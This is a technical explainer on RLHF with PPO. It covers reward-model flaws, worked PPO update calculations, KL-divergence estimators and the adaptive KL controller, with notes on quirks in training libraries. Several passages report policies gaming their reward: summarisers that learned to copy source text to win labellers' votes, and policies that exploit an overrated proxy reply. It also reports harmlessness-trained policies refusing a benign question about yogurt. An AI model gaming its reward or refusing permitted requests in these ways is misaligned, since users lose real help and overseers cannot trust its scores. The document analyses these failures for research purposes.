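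Their introduction gives a higher figure of 71% for Reddit posts, which matches none of the reported comparisons, and they do not explain the difference. Sampling error is unlikely to be the cause, because it is only about 1.5 percentage points on 1,024 articles. The figure may come from an earlier run, or from a mix-up with the policy's copying rate on the same task, which was also 71%. The 64% figure is better documented.

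That number comes from individual training runs, whose results varied considerably. In the same set of comparisons, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The online advantage appeared on both summary tasks, but its size is uncertain.

Collecting labels online also made them harder to check. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. The team planned to switch to batches, training a policy against a fixed reward model, collecting labels on its output, and repeating.

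### The smart copiers

The summarisation policies show what a reward model can learn from labels with a consistent flaw. OpenAI's researchers counted how many summary sentences came word for word from the source and checked 30 summaries per model and task for accuracy.

| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
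| People | 1.1% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, which explains part of the result, but not why labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI summed up the labellers' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat the trained policy on both tasks, with 55% and 60% of the votes.

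A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the same people had labelled the held-out data using the same shortcut. The reward model favoured copying more as it got better at predicting those labels.

The KL penalty did not prevent copying either, and a rough calculation suggests it was too small. Restricting a model to outcomes it already produces with probability *q* gives a KL divergence of ln(1/*q*) nats from the original model. Untuned GPT-2 copied 8.3% of its sentences on news articles, so always copying adds about 2.5 nats per sentence. At β = 0.1, the value for that task, the penalty is 0.25 per sentence, or 0.75 for a three-sentence summary if each sentence is copied independently. On Reddit posts, where β was 0.03, the penalty for three sentences was about 0.30. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1, so rating copied summaries one standard deviation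 higher would more than offset either three-sentence penalty.

The KL penalty for copying cannot be the whole explanation. The supervised model copied news sentences about twice as often as untuned GPT-2, so a policy that started from it should have incurred a smaller penalty for copying. Yet that policy copied only 30% of its sentences, compared with 98% for the policy that started from untuned GPT-2. The better starting model evidently helped in some other way, though on at least 74% of articles labellers still preferred the policy that copied almost everything.

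### What held-out accuracy says about usefulness in PPO

Larger reward models usually score better on held-out comparisons, but small differences in accuracy can hide large differences in what the models have learned. Huang and colleagues measured accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They then compared the models' choices with those of GPT-3.5 to check for overfitting. The two larger models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time, but the smallest agreed only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

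Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in how useful they are for training. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models (2025)*, reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on preference tests, but the larger one was clearly better for reinforcement learning. In *FLOORA (2026)*, which trains models for architectural design, accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off within a few thousand steps. Larger models reached higher accuracy and gained more from training with a reward model.

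Public benchmarks predict some uses of a reward model better than others. On most RewardBench 2 tasks, a reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best 3- and 4-billion-parameter models scored 74.7 and 75.5, close to a 70-billion-parameter model at 76.1. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies.

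Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models at β = 0.05. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good ones, provided they matched the policy in model lineage and training prompts. These two conditions mattered more than the score. Results dropped sharply when either was not met, and some of the highest-scoring reward models brought no improvement. They advise copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model. Small projects that build the reward model from their own SFT model, as Haque and colleagues did, already meet the lineage condition.

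*Personalized RewardBench (2026)* also finds that benchmark results correlate only weakly with PPO results in tests of individual users' preferences. The rank correlation was 0.37 for its own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others.

Razin and colleagues offer one reason for the mismatch. Choosing the best of several replies depends only on how the reward model ranks them, but policy training also depends on how far apart their scores are. If a policy's likely replies all get nearly the same score, the objective is almost flat and learning is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance within prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

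They tested this by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. Training with RLOO, a method related to PPO that needs less compute, raised the gold reward more slowly with this model than with reward models whose accuracy on the policy's replies was about 66% or lower. After one pass over the prompts, gains in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The second correlation is negative partly because the very small sample included the artificial model. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gains, at 0.94. High variance alone was not enough. One public reward model had the highest variance but poor accuracy, and training with it raised the proxy reward most without a matching gain in the gold reward.

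Accuracy is also a poor guide to which features a reward model relies on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of replies that isolate one feature. They chose the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. The paper traces such biases to the training data. Even a carefully collected dataset can contain a slight bias of this kind. In the Reddit comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, the median preferred summary was 32 tokens long and the median rejected one was 30.

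A second reward model can expose some of these errors, depending on where its data come from. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against the first model, its scores from that model kept rising, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains no longer appeared in the second model's scores. The two models had overfitted to different chance patterns, but any shortcut common to all the labellers would have affected both. Detecting such a shortcut requires a reward model trained on data from a different source. *Which Preferences to Train On? (2026)* describes policies trained for harmlessness that refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a separate one penalised them.

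## One PPO update, step by step

In each round of PPO, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code calculates which tokens did better or worse than expected. The code takes several gradient steps on those replies, then discards them and samples new ones. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used 1,024 replies per round and four gradient steps on each batch, so a run of 2 million replies had about 1,950 rounds.

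### From one score to a reward for each token

In their 2023 Hugging Face post, Huang and colleagues work through an example with the prompt "usually" and the reply ", he would", which GPT-2 splits into three tokens. The table shows this reply after training has moved the policy slightly away from the reference. It uses β = 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
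|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Log-ratio | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Minus β times the log-ratio | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | −0.0953 |
| Reward-model score | – | – | 0.4 |
| Reward for the token | 0.0497 | 0.0064 | 0.3047 |

The policy gives "would" a probability of 3.9%, up from 2.1% under the reference, and pays for the increase. The comma has become less likely, so it earns a small bonus. The reward model judges only the finished reply, so its score arrives with the last token. Writing ℓ for the log-ratio and *T* for the number of tokens, the reward for token *t* is

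$$R_t=-\beta\,\ell_t\quad(t<T),\qquad R_T=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_T$$

The post mistakenly adds β times the log-ratio, whereas Ziegler and colleagues subtract it. With the correct sign, the three rewards sum to 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.261 ≈ 0.361, where 0.4 is the score, 0.15 is β and 0.261 is the reply's log-ratio. With the wrong sign, they sum to 0.439, and the policy is rewarded for moving away from the reference.

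### Values and advantages

A reward of 0.3 is good only if the policy usually gets less, so PPO trains a value function that takes the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the total reward still to come. In OpenAI's code, the value function is an extra output on the policy network. Its weights start at zero, so its first predictions are all zero.

The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than the value function predicted. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, compute it in two steps:

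$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

*V_t* is the prediction just before token *t*, and the value after the last token is zero. Each δ is the prediction error at one token, and the advantage adds up the errors from that token onward. The discount γ is 1 in Ziegler and colleagues' work, so a reward at the end of the reply counts in full at the beginning. λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count towards an early token's advantage. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual remaining reward minus the prediction, which is accurate on average but noisy. A lower λ relies more on the value function.

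Suppose the value function predicts 0.30 before the comma, 0.40 before "he" and 0.25 before "would" (invented figures), and λ is 0.95, a common choice.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| Value before the token | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| δ | 0.150 | −0.144 | 0.055 |
| Advantage | 0.063 | −0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whitened advantage | 0.76 | −1.41 | 0.65 |

The prediction dropped from 0.40 to 0.25 after the policy generated "he", so that token gets a negative advantage even though the reply as a whole did better than expected. The KL penalty reduces the advantage of "would" from 0.150 to 0.055.

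The last row comes from whitening, which subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Real code computes both over a whole minibatch, not one reply. Whitening keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes. Because the reward already includes the penalty, whitening rescales score and penalty together and doesn't change the balance between them.

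OpenAI's code also whitens the rewards before it computes advantages, a step the example skips. Whitening rescales the rewards' spread but keeps their mean. If *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation, a reward *R* becomes *R*/*s* + *m*(1 − 1/*s*). The second term adds the same amount at every token, so when replies differ in length, it rewards or penalises longer ones. This made no difference in OpenAI's style tasks, which used a fixed 24 tokens, but it matters if the code is reused for chat replies, which vary in length.

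### The clipped loss

The gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the probability of the others. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the replies. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio ρ, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It maximises the average over tokens of

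$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, usually with ε = 0.2. The token "would" has a whitened advantage of 0.65, so the objective rises as the token's probability rises from 3.9%, until the ratio reaches 1.2 at a probability of 4.7%. Beyond that the objective is flat and the token no longer affects the update. The token "he" has a negative advantage, so its objective goes flat once the ratio falls to 0.8.

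Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability moves the wrong way. If the ratio for "would" fell to 0.7, the unclipped term would be 0.455 and the clipped term 0.52. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the update can correct the mistake.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. With no clip or penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task repeated steps on the same data left the policy much worse than random.

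Clipping only removes the incentive to move a token's ratio past the limit. All tokens share the same weights, so an update driven by other tokens can still push the ratio past it. Huang and colleagues recorded ratios from 0.74 to 1.23 early in a run of OpenAI's original code.

The same gradient steps train the value function by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The usual target is the old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 0.363, 0.308 and 0.305 for the three tokens. OpenAI's code clips changes in the value predictions in much the same way.

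### Small steps can still go far

The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same reference model, whereas clipping compares it with the version that sampled the current batch, which changes every round.

The token "would" has a probability of 2.1% under the reference. If it grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round, it reaches 13% after ten rounds and 80% after twenty, and no round has broken the clip limit. Divergence can also grow faster than the number of steps. For two Gaussian distributions of equal width, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between their means, so ten steps of 0.02 nats in the same direction add up to 2 nats. (The first PPO update on one of the robot tasks moved the policy by about 0.02 nats.)

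The penalty can't replace the clip, because the code computes each token's penalty once, when the policy samples the reply, and holds it fixed during all four gradient steps. Within a round, only the clip and the size of the steps limit how far the policy moves. The penalty increases only in the next round, when new replies have larger log-ratios.

The original PPO paper includes a different KL penalty, as an alternative to clipping. This penalty grows with distance from the policy that sampled the data, not from a frozen reference. Its best setting had an average score of 0.74 on the robot tasks, lower than clipping. A setting called "KL" in PPO training software may refer to either penalty.

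### Estimating KL from samples

The average log-ratio of sampled replies is the simplest estimate of KL divergence, and the field calls it k1. In *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post, the lead author of the PPO paper described two alternatives with less noise. In terms of the log-ratio ℓ, the three are

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\,\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$$

The estimator k3 adds e^(−ℓ) − 1 to ℓ. Here e^(−ℓ) is the reference's probability divided by the policy's, which averages 1 over the policy's own samples, so the added term is zero on average. When the two models are close, the term offsets much of the variation in ℓ. k3 is also never negative.

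The two-reply moon example shows how the estimators behave. The reference gives replies A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The table gives the average and standard deviation of a single-sample estimate for one policy close to the reference and one further away.

| | Policy 0.6/0.4 (true KL 0.020) | Policy 0.9/0.1 (true KL 0.368) |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.020 ± 0.199 | 0.368 ± 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.285 ± 0.337 |
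| k3 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, k3 is correct on average and has about one thirty-sixth of the noise of k1. Further away, k3 is no longer less noisy than k1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in general terms and adds that the variance of k3 can be infinite.

A single reply's k1 is negative whenever the policy gives that reply a lower probability than the reference does, and the average over a small batch can also be negative. For the 0.6/0.4 policy, this happens in about 27% of batches of 32 replies.

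*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise with Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces the sampled token's log-ratio at each position with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. These exact terms cannot be negative, so their sum cannot be negative either. The models already compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but storing them takes memory.

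### When the measured KL is wrong

If the average stays negative over many large batches, noise is not a plausible explanation. The usual suspect is that the replies did not come from the distribution whose probabilities the code is using. Suppose they came from some other distribution *q*. Then the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

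which is negative whenever *q* is closer to the reference than to the policy.

A mismatch in sampling temperature can easily cause this. Sampling at a temperature below 1 divides the network's raw outputs (logits) by that temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose the policy gives two replies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.65 and 0.35. The true KL is 0.005 nats. If the code samples at temperature 0.7 but computes log-probabilities at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is −0.003, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the mismatch by building the temperature into the starting model. When Huang and colleagues left out the scaling in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

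Sampling only from the most likely tokens, or forbidding the end-of-text token until a reply reaches a minimum length, creates the same kind of mismatch. OpenAI's style-task code did neither, and it always sampled the full 24 tokens, even after an end-of-text token. Hugging Face's library can stop at that token, so a port that uses it has to change the library's settings to match.

Padding causes a different set of errors. Replies in a batch differ in length, so code fills the short ones with padding tokens, which it should leave out of every sum. GPT-2 has no padding token, so people commonly reuse its end-of-text token. A mask that removes every copy of that token also removes the real end of each reply, and the model no longer learns when to stop. Without a mask, the KL includes the padding. Padding placed before the prompt can also shift the position numbers given to the network, which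 changes the log-probabilities of real tokens.

A quick test catches many of these bugs. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so every log-ratio should be zero up to rounding. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would also break this equality, so OpenAI's code disables it. The test does not catch a temperature mismatch, because identical models give the same log-probabilities at any shared temperature, so the sampling settings need a separate check.

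Plotting k1 alongside k3 also helps. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 stays nonnegative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. In the temperature example, k3 averages 0.005, which looks normal. Huang and colleagues suspect that overly large early updates can also lead to negative KL. A later section covers the relevant optimiser settings.

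### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

So far the KL penalty has been part of the reward, as is standard when PPO is used for chat models. Another option is to add a KL estimate to the loss as a separate term and backpropagate through it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this with the k3 estimator. GRPO is a popular method that replaces the value function with a comparison of several replies to the same prompt.

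An estimator can give the right value for the KL divergence and still give the wrong gradient. Liu and colleagues treat a reply as a single choice and show that the true gradient of the KL divergence is the average of ℓ times the gradient of the reply's log-probability. Each of the other versions puts some multiplier in place of ℓ. The table gives that multiplier for the comma, "would", and reply D, which the proxy overrates in the earlier moon example. At β = 0.5, the best policy in that example raised D's probability from 1% to 56%, a log-ratio of 4.02.

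| Version | Multiplier | "," | "would" | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ℓ | −0.33 | 0.64 | 4.02 |
| k2 in the loss | ℓ | −0.33 | 0.64 | 4.02 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − e^(−ℓ) | −0.39 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k3 in the reward | e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | 0.06 | 0.16 | 3.04 |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, because every sampled token's log-probability gradient gets the same multiplier. Since probabilities must sum to one, this term averages to zero and adds only noise to the update.

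With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is close to ℓ for small changes but never exceeds 1. Relative to the correct gradient, the restraint is therefore weakest on replies that the policy has made far more likely than the reference did, which is where an overrated score does the most damage. In the three-reply moon example at β = 1, the correct gradient leads to a policy that gives D a probability of 11% and has a true score of 0.42. With k3 in the loss, D's probability is 61% and the true score is −0.44. A higher β helps, but the best true score with k3 at any β is about 0.38, compared with 0.44 for the correct gradient.

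Two recent papers reach the same conclusions about the gradients. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) states that, when used in the loss, k1 has the right value but the wrong gradient, k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient, and k3 follows the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also lists k3+, a workaround in the training library verl that reports the value of k3 but uses a correct gradient.

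k1 in the reward matches k2 in the loss only for whole replies sampled from the current policy. If the code applies k2 token by token, each token is penalised only for its own log-ratio, whereas a penalty in the reward also penalises early tokens for the divergence they cause later. PPO has samples from the current policy only at the first gradient step of each round. A penalty in the reward passes through the importance ratio and the clip like any other reward, but Liu and colleagues point out that code with a separate KL loss usually omits this correction.

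Whitening causes a further difference because it rescales the advantages but not a separate loss term. In the three-token example it divides the advantages by 0.07, so a separate penalty with β = 0.15 would have the weight of one with β = 0.01. The same β can therefore have very different effects in two training libraries.

Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,300 mathematics prompts with β = 0.5. Runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty. Runs with k2 in the loss stayed closer to the reference and had steadier rewards than runs with k3.

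*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, also on mathematics. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β tested. This is probably because k3 can push probabilities the wrong way. The comma in the table is already less likely than under the reference, yet k3 lowers its reward instead of raising it, so the comma becomes less likely still. Several runs with k1 in the loss were unstable, which is consistent with that term adding only noise. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave better final results. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

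Both groups used rewards that check answers against a known solution, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Their results show which versions train well, but not how much each one protects against a faulty proxy. The argument about the multiplier is a better guide to that, and it also favours k1 in the reward. Practice is mixed, however, and according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the open-instruct training code applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss.

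### Clipping the log-ratio

Some implementations also clip the log-ratio to the range [−τ, τ], where τ is a chosen threshold, so that one extreme reply cannot dominate the estimated penalty. This is separate from PPO's clip on the importance ratio.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how this affects the accuracy of the objective. For a trained policy, they bound the gap between its measured objective, computed with a learned reward and a clipped penalty on *n* prompts with *K* replies each, and its true objective, which uses the true reward and the full penalty. The bound has three parts.

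Sampling error comes first. For true and learned rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most (1 + 2βτ)α with probability 1 − δ, where

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}$$

A lower τ narrows the range of the penalty and so reduces this part. More data reduces it too.

The clipping error is at most β times the average amount clipped off. Clipping changes the objective, so this error does not depend on *n* or *K*, and no amount of data removes it.

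The remaining part, the reward model's error, is at most the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. In the three-reply moon example, the proxy is wrong only about D, by 4 points, and D has 1% probability under the reference, so the root-mean-square error is 0.4. The factor is 1.5 for the best policy at β = 1 and 5.6 at β = 0.5, which gives bounds of 0.60 and 2.24. The actual gaps between proxy and true score are 0.45 and 2.22.

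Tang and colleagues also derive the threshold that minimises their bound, which clips a fraction 2α of the log-ratios. With one reply per prompt and 95% confidence, it clips the most extreme 19% for 1,000 prompts and 6% for 10,000. For 32 prompts, 2α exceeds 1 and the best threshold is zero, which removes the penalty. That cannot be sensible advice for training with small batches. The bound concerns how accurately a batch measures the objective of a given policy, and a penalty of zero adds no error to that measurement.

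Clipping during training also changes the policy that PPO settles on. With the penalty in the reward, PPO settles when every reply earns the same net reward, because no reply then has an advantage over the others. Suppose that β = 1 in the moon example and the code clips log-ratios at 2 nats. Once D is more than e² = 7.4 times as likely as under the reference, its net reward stays at 3 − 2 = 1 however likely it becomes. Reply A also has a net reward of 1 at its original probability of 0.35, and B does at 0.64/e = 0.24. That leaves D with a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.11 without clipping, and the true score falls from 0.42 to −0.06. Clipping weakens the penalty on the replies whose probabilities have moved furthest from the reference, so a project that clips should track how often clipping happens and what the affected replies look like.

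## The controller that adjusts the penalty

Runs with the same β but different random seeds can finish at quite different KL divergences from the reference policy. A policy that has moved further from the reference usually earns more proxy reward, so the difference in reward between two such runs partly reflects their difference in KL. To avoid this, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL for some experiments, measured the policy's KL on each batch, and raised β when it was above the target or lowered β when it was below.

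### The rule, worked by hand

Each update first computes a relative error, limited to 20% in either direction, and then multiplies β by a number close to 1:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+K_\beta\,e_t)$$

The gain *K_β* is 0.1. If the target is 6 nats and the batch averages 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. The clip limits the change in β to 2% per update.

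The clip matters most when KL is above the target, because the relative error has no upper limit. The error should never fall below −1, since true KL is never negative. Without the clip, one faulty batch with a measured KL of 60 nats against a target of 6 would multiply β by 1.9.

The table shows eight updates of the rule, using the starting values for the style tasks, β = 0.15 and a target of 6 nats. The KL readings are invented and change much faster than they would in a real run.

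| Update | Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | Multiplier | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.1470 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.1441 |
| 3 | 3.6 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.1412 |
| 4 | 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.1398 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.1398 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.1412 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.1440 |
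| 8 | 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.1440 |

The KL is exactly on target at updates 5 and 8, but β differs, because it depends on the errors in between.

The 2023 post by Huang and colleagues describes the rule slightly wrongly. It says that the controller acts when the KL between the current policy and the previous one leaves a target range. The code in the same post has no such range, and any difference from the target changes β. PyTorch's documentation page *AdaptiveKLController* correctly describes the input as the KL between the newest policy and the initial one.

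### Why β falls before it rises

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". In control theory, a proportional controller sets its output according to the current error. Here the error sets the change in log β, so β itself reflects the sum of all past errors:

$$\log\beta_t\approx\log\beta_0+K_\beta\sum_{i<t}e_i$$

Control engineers call this integral control. β keeps changing until the KL reaches its target, so nobody has to know the right β in advance. If the reward model's scores doubled in scale, β would eventually double too. Under a purely proportional rule, β could stay away from its starting value only while the KL was off target.

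The controller's disadvantage is that it lets the KL overshoot the target. The policy starts out identical to the reference, so the KL starts at zero and the first errors are as negative as the clip allows. β falls until the KL reaches the target and rises only after the KL has passed it.

Suppose the KL grows by 0.05 nats per update and reaches 6 nats after 120 updates. By then β has fallen from 0.15 to about 0.017. Getting back to 0.15 takes at least another 110 updates, during which the KL is above its target and the penalty is reduced. With Gaussian scores and a standard deviation of 1, a policy at its optimum needs β = 0.29 to stay at 6 nats, so in this example the controller moves β away from the required value for the first 120 updates.

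A simple model shows what happens near the target. Let *x* be the relative error and *v* the logarithm of β divided by the value that would hold the target. The controller changes *v* by *K_β x* per update. In the Gaussian case, the optimum's KL is proportional to 1/β², so a small change *v* shifts it by a relative amount of −2*v*. If the policy closes a fraction 1/τ of the gap to that optimum at each update, then

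$$\dot v=K_\beta\,x,\qquad \dot x=\frac{-2v-x}{\tau}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ddot x+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\dot x+\frac{2K_\beta}{\tau}\,x=0$$

where dots mean rates of change per update. This is the equation of a damped spring. The KL swings back and forth around the target whenever τ is greater than 1/(8*K_β*), which is 1.25 updates at the published gain. A language model trained in small steps probably responds much more slowly than that. If τ is 50 updates, each swing lasts about 100 updates and each peak is 37% as high as the one before. With a gain of 0.01, each peak is only 3% as high as the last, but a swing lasts about 360 updates and β moves a tenth as fast.

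When Huang and colleagues reproduced the style tasks with GPT-2 XL, the KL in one run reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. They attribute it to an optimiser setting that made the early updates too large. The controller could not respond in proportion because it clips the relative error. At 17.5 nats the error is 1.92, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises no faster than it would at 7.2 nats.

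A target that the policy cannot reach causes a different failure. In the three-reply moon example, even a policy that always answers with D is only 4.6 nats from the reference. With a target of 6, the error never rises above −0.2, so β shrinks by 2% at every update until the penalty is negligible and the policy settles on D, the worst reply. A real chat model can move much further than 4.6 nats, but a low learning rate or a short run can still keep it below the target throughout training.

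A bug that makes the measured KL negative has the same effect. The controller clips the error to −0.2, so β falls at the maximum rate. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, used to print a warning when the average KL fell below −1.

### How fast β can move

At 2% per update, β takes 35 updates to double. The style runs had about 1,950 updates, so the controller had time to reach almost any value. Most libraries, however, replace the constant gain with a ratio:

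$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,\Big(1+e\,\frac{n}{H}\Big)$$

Here *n* is the number of steps since the last update and *H* is a setting called the horizon, which was 10,000 for the style tasks.

The word "step" could mean a gradient step, a PPO round or a token. In TRL's older PPO trainer, a step is one sampled reply, because the source code calls the controller once per batch and passes it the batch size multiplied by the number of parallel processes. The same reading fits the original settings, since 1,024 replies divided by 10,000 gives a gain of 0.102, close to the published 0.1.

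The table shows the resulting speeds for a horizon of 10,000.

| Replies per update | Largest change in β per update | Updates needed to double β |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.05% | 34 |
| 512 | 1.02% | 68 |
| 256 | 0.51% | 136 |
| 32 | 0.064% | 1,083 |

β takes about 35,000 replies to double, whatever the batch size. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million replies per run, but small-scale runs may use far fewer. In a run of 250 updates with 32 replies each, as Haque and colleagues used, β can rise by at most 17% or fall by at most 15%. If it starts at 0.2, it finishes between 0.17 and 0.23. The penalty is therefore almost fixed, even if it is labelled adaptive in the configuration, and the starting β and the learning rate largely determine the final KL.

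Setting the horizon to the batch size divided by the desired gain solves this. For batches of 32 and a gain of 0.1, the horizon is 320. The RL4LMs library avoids the problem by using the formula as published, with a gain of 0.1 per update and no horizon. Over 250 updates, this formula could change β more than a hundredfold.

A faster controller also reacts more to noise. For a Gaussian optimum at 6 nats, the log-ratios of individual replies have a standard deviation of √12, or 3.5 nats. The average over 32 replies then has a standard error of 0.6 nats, which is 10% of the target. At a gain of 0.1, a 10% error moves β by 1%, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel over successive updates. Noise from small batches therefore does not rule out the published gain, although the swings around the target remain.

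### What to check in the code

Other libraries count steps differently. PyTorch's controller takes a list of KL values and uses its length as *n*. If a user passes a single batch average, *n* is 1 and β changes by at most 0.002% per update. verl uses the same formula, but the controller's source describes *n* only as the number of steps taken, so how fast β changes depends on the code that calls the controller.

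The older TRL trainer counts replies across all processes, so adding GPUs without reducing the batch on each one speeds up the controller. It also measures the KL before a round's gradient steps and changes β after them, so each new β is based on the policy from one round earlier.

The trainer also computes the controller's KL reading with the estimator the user chose for the penalty. One option, "abs", takes the absolute value of each token's log-ratio. For the reply ", he would", the log-ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. Their sum is 0.26 nats, but their absolute values add up to 1.01. With "abs", a controller with a target of 6 would therefore keep the policy much closer to the reference than it would with the ordinary estimator.

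A `target_kl` value copied between verl and the older TRL trainer would control something different. In verl, `target_kl` is the controller's target for KL from the reference. In the older TRL trainer, that target is named `target`, and `target_kl` belongs to an optional early-stopping check. The check measures how far the policy has moved from the version that sampled the current batch, and ends the round's gradient steps if the distance exceeds 1.5 times `target_kl`.

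### PPO's original adaptive penalty

The KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues compared with clipping in 2017 also had an adaptive version. After each round, this version measures the KL between the policy that sampled the batch and the updated policy. β doubles if this KL is more than 1.5 times the target, halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise stays the same.

This rule can multiply β by eight in three rounds, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' controller needs about 105 updates. Such large jumps are tolerable because the distance resets to zero every round. An update that goes too far increases the next penalty, but the next measurement does not include the excess. KL from a frozen reference carries over between rounds, so a policy that has gone too far has to move back.

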